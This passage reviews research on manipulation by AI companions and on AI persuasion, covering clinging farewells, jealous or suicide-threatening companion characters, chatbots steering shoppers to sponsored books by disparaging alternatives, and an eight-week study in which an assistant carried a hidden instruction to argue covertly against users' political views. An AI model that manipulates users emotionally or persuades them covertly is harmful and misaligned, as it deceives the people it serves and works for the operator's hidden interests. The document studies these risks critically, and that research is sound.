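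The hint, by contrast, made people no more likely to want to leave the app or criticise it than a neutral farewell did. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. In the experiment, though, they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so at least some of them noticed and didn't much mind. They may be right not to mind a single "one more thing", but the experiment didn't measure how they would feel after many of them.

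A company that trusted these results would drop the begging and keep the hints, so market pressure might remove the tactics that offend people but leave the one that works best.

### Patterns that exploit a relationship

Audits and short experiments can't follow a relationship as it develops. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Six had dated a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

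Some companions kept asking for care. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she meant it. A student who told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying got a reply asking whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another woman's companion acted so jealous of her boyfriend that she began calling the boyfriend "my boy best friend" in their chats. She knew that the companion was software and still changed what she said to avoid conflict with it.

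When a woman argued with her AI boyfriend on an app called BIMOBIMO, he would block her and she would have to win him back. The app allowed a limited number of free messages a day, and she used them up quickly during arguments and then had to pay for more. The company may not have planned this, since a character who sulks and a limit that applies to everyone could have this effect by coincidence. Coincidence would be a poor explanation if arguments became more common as users approached the limit, which the company could check in its logs.

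Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour a relationship-based deceptive pattern. It exploits people's impulse to form and look after relationships, so that they serve the product's interests instead of their own. The idea also covers tricks that predate generative AI, such as websites that make customers refuse a discount by clicking "No, I like paying full price" and children's apps in which a cartoon character urges the child to do something. Unlike a button, which can shame someone only once per click, a companion can keep up the pressure for months by acting hurt, making up and acting hurt again.

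It is often hard to say whether the user loses out. One participant said that his companion shared his experience of being autistic in a family that did not understand. This was false, since the companion had no family, but the conversations helped his mental health and he thought they were worth the $40 he paid. Someone who called this exploitation would have to explain why his own assessment is wrong.

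With only 16 participants, the study can show that something happens and what it is like, but not how often. One participant's companion threatened suicide when she tried to leave. Even if the sample had been random, the true rate of such threats could have been anywhere from under 1% to about 30%. But the researchers recruited through online communities and approached some people who had already posted about their experiences, and people with dramatic stories are more likely to post.

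A small sample is more likely to include common behaviour than rare behaviour. If one user in ten had experienced something, 16 random users would have about an 80% chance of including at least one of them. Several participants described companions that asked for reassurance or always had another question, so these behaviours are probably not rare. De Freitas and colleagues found similar behaviour by a different method, which makes the finding more credible. Neither study shows how common such behaviour is in long relationships.

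### Designed, learned or copied

Chen and Hiniker write that companions are "designed to hold onto their users", but interviews with users cannot show what designers did. De Freitas and colleagues do not establish where the manipulative goodbyes came from. There are three main possible sources, and one app could combine them all.

Someone at the company may have designed the behaviour. Someone certainly designed the interface, since a person must have decided to put Linky's coins on the subscription screen. Such deliberate design is also common in games, according to GamesRadar+'s *When I was growing up, games were designed to be fun*, which reports on a video by Chris Wilson, a co-creator of Path of Exile, about the hooks that keep players logging in or spending. A company can also design a character's conversation by instructing the model to keep users talking, but no published evidence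 shows that any company behind these apps has done so.

The model may have learned the behaviour in training. Suppose a company compares two replies to a goodbye and rewards the model for the one that gets more messages back. "Sleep well" gets none, and "Wait, I have to tell you something" gets three. After thousands of such comparisons, the model will produce more replies like the second, though nobody at the company has asked for them and perhaps nobody has noticed.

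Or the model may have copied the behaviour from fiction. Language models learn from text that includes romances and online role-play in which lovers cling, sulk and grab each other by the arm. Users also write many of the characters. The companion that threatened suicide was a Character.AI character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel, which the woman who dated him had not read. Linky has a category for "yandere" characters, a type from Japanese fiction whose love is obsessive and sometimes violent, and a model that plays one faithfully will behave the same way.

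The farewell study offers weak evidence that the apps' manipulative replies seem to come from melodrama in fiction rather than careful optimisation. If the apps had trained their models to maximise engagement after a goodbye, the hint should have been their most common tactic, because it worked best and annoyed people least. Instead it made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. The apps used "I need you" more often, although it gained the least time and put people off. The evidence is weak because the experiment used strangers, and a tactic that fails on them may work on devoted users. Training could also have aimed at something else, such as high ratings for each reply.

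Flourish shows that a companion can let people go, but it doesn't show why the other apps fail to, because it differs from them in its purpose, characters and business model. A better test would vary the character and the AI model separately to see which affects the goodbyes.

Daniel has the same trouble getting to bed whatever the cause, but the fix depends on it. A company can remove a bad instruction in an afternoon. If the training rewards long conversations, forbidding one phrase will probably lead the model to use another that works as well, so the company has to change what it rewards. Behaviour copied from fiction poses a different problem, because some users want a jealous vampire. The company could let the vampire be jealous within the story and still have him accept a real goodbye.

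The cause also affects how much blame the company deserves, but less so as time passes. A company may not have known in 2024 that its characters begged users to stay. De Freitas and colleagues published their results in 2025 and named the apps. A company that has read those results and left its characters unchanged has chosen to keep the behaviour, whatever first caused it.

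## How strongly AI conversation persuades

A hint of "one more thing" kept people in a conversation for another minute or so, but it was not an attempt to change their minds. Researchers usually test whether a chatbot can do that by paying people to talk to one instructed to persuade them.

### How to read a persuasion experiment

Suppose 1,000 people rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agree that their city should ban cars from its centre. Half, chosen at random, then discuss the ban with a chatbot that argues for it, while the other half chat about gardening. Everyone then rates the ban again. The first group's average rises from 50 to 61, and the second group's rises from 50 to 52. The effect is 9 points, since whatever raised the second group's average by 2 points presumably raised the first group's too.

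An average shift in opinion of 9 points can come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. Researchers also use percentage points for the share of people who do something, such as signing a petition. In that case, a 9-point effect means that nine more people in every hundred did it.

Because studies use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers normally vary:

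effect in standard deviations = (average with persuasion − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

If ratings of the car ban have a standard deviation of 30 points, the effect is 0.3 standard deviations.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report that a single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, moved people 0.36 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, or 0.49 points on the survey's five-point scale. The researchers also treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a referendum in which neutral people voted no. By that measure, the chatbot's side gained 21 percentage points.

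The last figure describes the same conversations as the others. It sounds the most dramatic because someone who moves from neutral to mild support changes their vote, so a small shift in opinion can move many votes if enough people start near neutral. These figures also measure only the effect of such a conversation once it happens. The effect was about a tenth as large when a chatbot worked its arguments into eight weeks of ordinary use.

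### Political opinions and the power of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of persuasive AI conversations. Nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, the conversations moved people's agreement by 9.4 points out of 100, or 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

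Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times the computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. Later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to differ only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the user's mind most, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A company that runs a companion app would not need a giant model to achieve this. The method resembles training a companion to choose the reply that keeps people talking, but it rewards changing their opinions instead.

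Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told to offer facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies closer to a companion app's usual manner did worse than the simple instruction: deep canvassing, which draws out a person's own experiences before arguing, and moral reframing, which puts the argument in terms of the listener's values.

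Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, whether or not the claims were true. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying does not seem to have made it persuasive, because telling another model to invent facts did not significantly increase persuasion. More plausibly, accuracy fell because a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of good ones.

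The researchers estimate that a model with every advantage they tested would move opponents by 26.5 points. Participants could have left after two exchanges and still been paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so many must have found the discussion at least tolerable. But they had signed up for a paid study, and Daniel, who opens his app to tell Ruth about his day, might have less patience for two dozen facts about rail ownership.

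### From opinions to actions

People can agree with a cause without acting on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. A control group talked to a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

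In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, the conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. In the second, with 9,950, the gain was 19.7 points. The effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave the organisation an extra 8 pence on average from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. In the second, they were 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25-pence donation to it.

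The AI's effects on opinions did not match its effects on actions. In the second experiment, it greatly increased petition signing but raised support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were also not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

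With so few versions to compare, the true correlation could be considerably higher. The eight strategies in the second experiment also produced similar numbers of signatures, 16.2 to 23.7 points more than the control group, which left little variation for changes in opinion to explain. The strategy of giving facts about the issue provides stronger evidence, because it was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act got more signatures, and a mixture of all the strategies got the most.

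The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but most of the signatures they produced came from people who did. Supporters need someone to ask them to sign and show them how, rather than more facts about pigs. An AI could therefore affect politics without changing many minds, if it could find people who already agreed with a cause and prompt them to act at a convenient moment.

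Signing a petition takes only a minute and an email address, so the results don't show whether nine minutes with a chatbot would get people to change how they vote or give up a weekend to campaign.

### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

Commercial persuasion is closer to what companion apps and games already do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. A randomly chosen fifth of the books they saw were sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

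Some people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, and the others asked a chatbot for recommendations. One version of the chatbot showed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. Another was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored one. A second experiment a few weeks later tested a persuasive chatbot with "Sponsored" labels and a warning beforehand, and another that was told to hide what it was doing.

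| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1 point |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5 points |
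| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Each person's accuracy score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias. The accuracy column gives the average of these scores.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. The result was similar for all five models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team.

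The chatbots steered shoppers toward sponsored books partly by making the alternatives sound less appealing. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they often attached warnings to the others. Conversations with more of these tactics were more likely to end with the shopper choosing a sponsored book. The researchers did not assign the tactics at random, though, so some shoppers may have both prompted more of the sales talk and been easier to persuade.

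Labels and a warning lowered the figure by 5.7 points, but the change was not statistically significant, and the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would leave most of the chatbot's influence intact. This complicates the test of whether influence would still work if people knew who was behind it, because the shoppers knew that a seller was paying and many still took the advice. But a "Sponsored" label does not tell them that the chatbot is playing down every other book.

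After choosing, people could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had merely given in would have taken the money. However, about two-thirds of every group took the dollar, even though books in the catalogue had an average price of $7.40. Many probably didn't care much which book they got, and a chatbot can easily sway a choice that matters so little. It might be much less persuasive when the stakes are higher, as in choosing a mortgage.

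Game shops offer many choices that players don't feel strongly about. Maya, for example, might have 300 costumes to choose from, so a character who praised one and showed no interest in the rest could have a large effect on what she bought.

### Whether tailoring to personal data helps

None of the results so far required the AI to have a profile of the user. An experiment has to compare the same AI with and without a profile to measure what the profile adds, and some of the best-known findings come from other comparisons.

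In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), people debated subjects such as school uniforms with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, its odds of moving people towards its side were 81% higher than those of a human opponent. But the human opponents in that comparison did not have the facts, so the figure reflects both the personal data and the difference between a person and GPT-4. The published estimates imply that GPT-4's odds were about 49% higher with the data than without it. If GPT-4 had a 50% chance of moving someone without the data, the data would raise that chance to about 60%. A gain of that size would matter, but the evidence for it only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.04).

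Other studies compare a message that fits the reader with one written for somebody else. In one experiment from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people said how much of $100 they would donate to politicians who used liberal or conservative messages. For each standard deviation increase in how liberal participants were, the liberal messages gained about $2 relative to the conservative ones. Part of this gap may arise because mismatched messages reduce donations, rather than because matched ones increase them. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested this with charity appeals. Appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, but correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one.

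Including a comparison group can change a study's conclusion about personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes four experiments by Lin and colleagues on political persuasion. In the first three, every participant received personalised answers, and a later analysis found that personalisation was the most effective strategy. The fourth included people whose answers were not personalised, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

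Studies that directly compare personalised messages with generic ones usually find little benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's messages were persuasive but that tailoring them to the reader made no significant difference. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. In the Science study, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the effect of a typical conversation.

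One possible reason is that most of these studies used the wrong data. Knowing that someone is 43 and went to university reveals little about what would change their mind. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, critics of Hackenburg and Margetts, argue that tailoring works only when it targets traits people care about, such as their moral values or personality. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that their result does not rule out gains from better models or methods.

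The Science study partly answers this objection, because its models also received each person's starting opinion and their explanation of it. That is probably the most relevant information to have before an argument, yet no method of using the data added more than a point. A chatbot may gain little from having this information in advance because it learns the same things once the conversation begins. If Daniel says that he opposes a car ban because his mother cannot walk far, any competent model will talk about disabled access. The bookshop chatbots also tailored their pitches to what shoppers told them, without records of earlier conversations.

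Personal details can even make an argument less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to decide whether a fictional city should follow expert advice and set aside money for the risks of a flood-barrier project. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. In some versions it explained this in terms of the participant's job or hobbies, and in some it added praise and emojis. With either addition alone, people's confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less on a 100-point scale than with the plain version. With both, the assistant was about as persuasive as the plain version. In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the money changed their minds.

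This experiment kept the arguments the same and changed only how they were presented. Explaining flood insurance to a keen baker in terms of sourdough, for instance, adds words but no new argument. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if an AI used personal data to choose a different argument.

### Five days of personalised advice

Personal data might have more effect over repeated conversations, but most of these experiments lasted one session. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Its 992 participants talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the model had a summary of a long survey about their lives and personalities. For another, it had notes from the previous days' conversations, and for a third, it had neither.

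After the first session, people with a personalised model were less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. Willingness rose in all three groups during the week, and by the fifth day the survey group had closed about half the gap. The researchers suggest that people may dislike a model that seems to know them before they have got to know it. That explanation fits the survey group better than the memory group, whose model had nothing to remember on the first day. But the memory group's model had the same instructions to personalise, so a clumsy attempt to be personal may have put people off more than the data did.

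At the end of the study, participants chose which of the model's suggested uses for a household object to accept. Those whose model had memory accepted about half a plausible suggestion more on average, but did not accept more of the impossible ones. This effect would be mildly useful to a persuader, but it came from an exploratory analysis and could easily be due to chance. Personalisation also did not make people feel closer to the model, which matches the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

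The experiment measured whether people wanted to follow advice about their own relationships, not whether the model could persuade them to adopt a position it had chosen. Five days of notes also contain much less information than a person might confide over a year. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation, and called for experiments that follow people over time.

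### What an intimate profile is worth

These results suggest that tailoring a political argument to someone's profile makes it only slightly more persuasive. The operator of Daniel's app knows that he is divorced and drinks on weeknights, but neither fact does much to strengthen a case for cheaper rail fares. A generic argument full of evidence would probably persuade him nearly as well, and anyone with access to a good model can produce one.

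The profile could be much more useful for deciding whom to approach, when, and about what. Daniel's chats might show that he already cares about fathers' rights, which would make him a good person to ask for a signature. They might also show that he is a promising customer for a sleep aid and that he is at his lowest on Sunday evenings. The experiments could not measure these advantages because they assigned petitions and the bookshop's sponsored titles at random, which an operator with a million transcripts would not have to do.

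Advertisers have always tried to find people who are likely to buy, and a companion's transcripts could simply make that search more accurate, especially for needs that people do not reveal by shopping or browsing. How much more accurate is unknown, and it probably varies a lot between advertising a sleep aid and advertising a political party.

### Strangers and companions

Participants in these experiments mostly talked to unfamiliar assistants, not to companions they were attached to or characters in a game they loved. Velez and colleagues point out that familiarity could increase trust and make a chatbot more persuasive. People might accept a claim from a friend but check the same claim from a stranger.

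But trust takes different forms, and some may not help a persuader. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who thought the assistant more competent moved further from the experts' view. People who felt more emotional trust in it moved less, once the researchers accounted for its perceived competence. The researchers measured trust after the conversation, so being persuaded may have affected how much trust people reported. In the experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much people gave to charity.

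Daniel could love talking to Ruth and still not think she knows much about pensions. He has also had a year to notice her mistakes, rather than a nine-minute conversation. But he may ask her about things he would never discuss with an unfamiliar assistant, such as whether to ring his brother, and her opinion on those subjects might influence him a great deal. None of these studies gave some users an argument from their own companion and others the same argument from a stranger, so they don't measure what the relationship adds.

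## Do data and attachment add up to influence at scale?

Barnes (2021) raised concerns about AI companions as persuaders before ChatGPT existed. *Risks from AI persuasion* notes that political views are hard to change. Canvassing has small effects, if any, and only about 5% of Americans moved between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. Barnes suggested that this resistance evolved because ancestors whom strangers could easily manipulate would have done badly, so few easy ways to manipulate people should remain. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, but nobody can hire millions of them to persuade people. AI companions might remove that limit. Barnes imagined a character tailored to one person that, after some months, would affect their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner does, but with opinions chosen by someone else.

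Barnes gave a 30% chance that about $100 million of extra effort could produce such a companion at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, but called these "very made-up numbers". Burtell and Woodside wrote in 2023 that long one-to-one contact creates familiarity, which a persuader can use, and leaves room for subtler methods. But they also noted that a chatbot has no body language, that its praise for a restaurant is worth less than a diner's because it has never eaten anything, and that people may distrust the company behind it.

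The comparison with a partner is the boldest part of the case and the hardest to check. Couples agree partly because people choose partners who already think like them. A wife who wants to move to the country would also have to live there, which gives her husband a reason to take her seriously. Ruth would lose nothing if Daniel followed her advice and regretted it. But after a year she is hardly a stranger to him, so Barnes's evolutionary argument gives little reason to think he would resist her influence.

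### Five premises

The case for influence at scale depends on five premises:

1. Many people use these products.
2. A profile of the user helps to tailor the influence.
3. Attachment makes the user more receptive.
4. The character has occasions to raise the subject.
5. Someone has a motive to use all this and can avoid detection.

A weakness in one premise can undo the others, because the total is roughly a product:

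people influenced = users × share who hear the message × share of hearers whose minds change

Suppose an app has 10 million users, half of them hear a message, and 2 in every 100 who hear it change their minds. That would be 100,000 people with changed minds. If only 1 user in 100 hears the message, the number falls to 2,000.

The premise about reach is well supported. In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a report for the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, Kopp (2026) reports that 64% of US teenagers have used AI chatbots and 30% use them daily. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario for 2026, nearly all teenagers tried romantic chatbots and 30% of young single people regularly used a companion. Gallup's finding that 33% of young people have used AI as a companion falls well short of that, since many of them may have tried it only once or twice. However, the argument needs users who are both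 numerous and attached. Replika's users are more devoted than ChatGPT's, but there are far fewer of them.

Profiles add less to an operator's influence than they seem to. In most experiments, personal data did little to make political arguments more persuasive, though it could still help an operator choose whom to approach and when. Kopp also argues that commercial AI increasingly infers during a conversation what will persuade the user, then discards the inference. If so, an operator's old transcripts would be less of an advantage.

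### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues offers some of the best evidence that data and attachment might add up to influence at scale, because the researchers randomly assigned people to warmer or colder models. Warm versions raised people's reliance on the model by 2.7 points out of 100. The reliance measure combined wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. The increase is small compared with the 10 points that warmth added to feeling understood, and people did not find the warm versions more helpful.

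Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as warmth did. Part of this increase is unsurprising, since people get more advice they can act on when they discuss a difficult sister than when they discuss rail policy. But the result suggests that a companion's influence may depend more on what people discuss with it than on how warm it is.

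Familiarity also seems to increase influence. In the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, people felt closer to the model with each session. They also rated it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than a friend or an expert. These changes happened together, so the experiment cannot show that feeling closer made people more willing to take advice. They might simply have found the advice useful.

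*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that perceived attachment rose by 61% among people who actively used an AI agent. Of 18 participants who said they had become emotionally attached, six called the agent a friend they could trust for advice.

By contrast, in the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, an assistant that added praise and emojis changed people's confidence in the experts less than a plain one did. The researchers suggest that the friendliness may have revealed an intent to persuade, and that people who want an accurate answer may prefer a cold but competent source. However, friendliness from a new assistant is a poor proxy for the attachment formed over a year with Ruth.

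No published experiment appears to have directly compared an argument from people's own long-term AI companion with the same argument from an unfamiliar assistant. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether attachment increases, reduces or has no effect on a companion's persuasive power.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

A persuader also needs an opportunity to bring up its topic. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues tried to measure what a more discreet operator could achieve.

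Researchers built a ChatGPT-like assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the assistant through tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. The researchers asked those who already used another AI to bring a summary of their preferences, so that the new assistant would have some information about them from the start. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

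The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group (1,422 people), the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income. It was to do this only when there was a natural opening, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. The other two groups used the assistant without this instruction. At the end, one of them (632 people) had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued about basic income. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

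Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the subject to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have backed similar ideas, and it relates to everyday worries about jobs and money.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in votes in an imagined referendum | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
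| Words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation (median) | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the impression that the AI was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The stealth effect was barely distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range of zero to about 0.07 standard deviations. The one-point change in votes was not statistically significant. The effect also did not build up over time. Participants answered a question about basic income every week, and none of those surveys showed a detectable difference between the groups.

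One problem was that basic income seldom came up. The assistant mentioned it in only 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then gave everyone in the experiment an economics story in their daily news digest and, a week later, suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had encountered basic income. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

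### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

If only half the people in a group hear an argument, the group's average change will be about half the change among those who heard it. To estimate the effect on the hearers, the researchers therefore divided the average by the share that the hidden instruction had caused to hear the argument:

effect on those who heard it = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The share here is 51%, not 60%, because some mentions of basic income did not argue the side the researchers had assigned. For example, arguments against it often began by acknowledging its benefits. The calculation also assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who did not hear the assigned side argued, which seems reasonable.

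An effect of 0.07 is still less than a fifth of the 0.36 from the overt conversation. If a stealth argument had worked as well as the overt one, the average across the group would have been about 0.18, more than five times what the researchers found, so most of the shortfall must have another cause.

Length probably limits stealth persuasion. A sentence or two about basic income, dropped into a discussion of somebody's budget, cannot contain the many facts that make AI persuasive in a dedicated debate. Extra repetition did not obviously make up for this. The researchers used earlier conversations to predict who would offer the most openings for persuasion. The top third of the stealth group had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but changed their views no more than the bottom third did. The groups differed by only about one short mention,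 so this result does not show that 50 mentions would have no effect.

Timing may also matter. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, while a stealth argument might have been weeks old by the time they measured its effect. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for an argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those who heard one was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the overt effect. These people differed from the others in how they used the assistant, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the pattern is real, an operator would gain most from knowing when someone was about to vote or buy something.

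Secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since the assistant could persuade people without declaring its purpose when they were already discussing the subject. In an earlier pilot, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, a hidden instruction told it to argue that social media benefits mental health, and for the rest, to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction.

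### What changes when the chatbot is a companion

The assistant in the experiment had to wait for people to mention jobs or money, but a companion can send the first message. Companions are meant to have interests of their own, so a message from Ruth at breakfast about an article she has supposedly read may seem less odd than a digression in an answer about sinus medicine.

If Ruth and every other character on her app raised basic income with every user, the share who heard the argument would rise from 51% to nearly 100%. The average effect would only double, to about 0.07 standard deviations, if each mention worked no better than in the experiment. To come close to 0.36, Ruth would have to hold a proper debate, but Daniel opened the app to talk about his day.

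Daniel would give Ruth many more openings on subjects he raises himself. He talks about his family, his sleep and his drinking, so she could bring up a sleep aid almost any evening. People seldom bring up politics, at least with general assistants. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude during a week in September 2026, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Some personal subjects lead to politics, as Daniel's divorce might lead to the family courts, but an operator could not count on every user having a grievance it could use.

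Users also have longer to build trust in a companion. Participants who trusted the researchers' assistant before the stealth phase moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who did not. The difference could easily be due to chance, and four weeks with a new assistant is weak evidence about users who have kept the same companion for years.

The effects do not necessarily accumulate over those years. The weekly surveys showed no build-up, and the pilot's effect faded. Barnes anticipated this problem and argued that a persuader only has to become a trusted source that the person consults again before the effect wears off, not convince anyone permanently. Companion apps are well suited to this because many users return every day. But Ruth would have to keep bringing up basic income, and Daniel might begin to wonder why.

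### What changes inside a game

A game's designer doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring up a policy. If the third level of Maya's game is set in a town that basic income has saved from poverty, everyone who reaches that level will see it. The designer also decides what works in the story, so a policy can succeed there because the designer wrote it that way.

This ensures that players encounter a message, but not that they believe it. Maya knows that the town is fictional, and she may be thinking about how to get past the guards. Burtell and Woodside describe Cicero, Meta's AI that negotiated with people in the strategy game Diplomacy and came first in an eight-game online tournament. Its opponents learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Cicero shows that AI can influence players' decisions within a game, where its proposals might help them win. It was not designed to change their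 views about anything outside the game.

Games can also surround a player with characters who agree with each other. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people watched one AI agent try to persuade another. They rated the persuader as more persuasive when the second agent gave in than when it resisted. However, neither version differed significantly from the control condition, so agreeing characters may add little influence. The ratings also measured how persuasive the agent seemed, not whether anyone changed their mind.

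Scripted game dialogue is easy to inspect because any player can record it and post the video. Dialogue generated during play is harder to check. One player's blacksmith might praise basic income while her friend's talks only about swords, and neither player would have a reason to compare them.

### Motives and the risk of detection

Advertising provides the clearest motive. Kopp examined nine large companies that offer AI chat and concluded that seven, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, were confirmed or likely to be showing ads in chats, using chats to target ads elsewhere, or both. "Confirmed or likely" combines strong and weak evidence, and ordinary advertising is not covert persuasion. But a company that already earns money this way would not need a new business model to have its characters recommend things.

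Operators also have a fairly clear incentive to keep a chatbot's persuasive intent secret when they have the choice. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants, found that disclosing this intent reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect.

Hiding the persuasion is harder. In the experiment on basic income, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less inclined to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust and actual use did not measurably fall, so the suspicion was mild. The consent form had also told participants that they might encounter persuasive material, which probably put some of them on their guard.

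*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a small experiment in which people seemed less alert. Its 53 participants found a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgements about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one. The researchers concluded that participants were unaware of the influence. That goes too far, because people can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them and still find it as likeable and convincing as a neutral one.

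An operator therefore faces a trade-off, because more forceful persuasion changes more minds but is easier to notice. Salvi and colleagues' bookshop chatbots lost much of their effect when told to be subtle. More forceful persuasion may also make the product worse. Velez and colleagues generated overtly persuasive replies to messages from the stealth group, then scored them and the stealth replies with a model trained to predict people's preferences. The stealth replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher.

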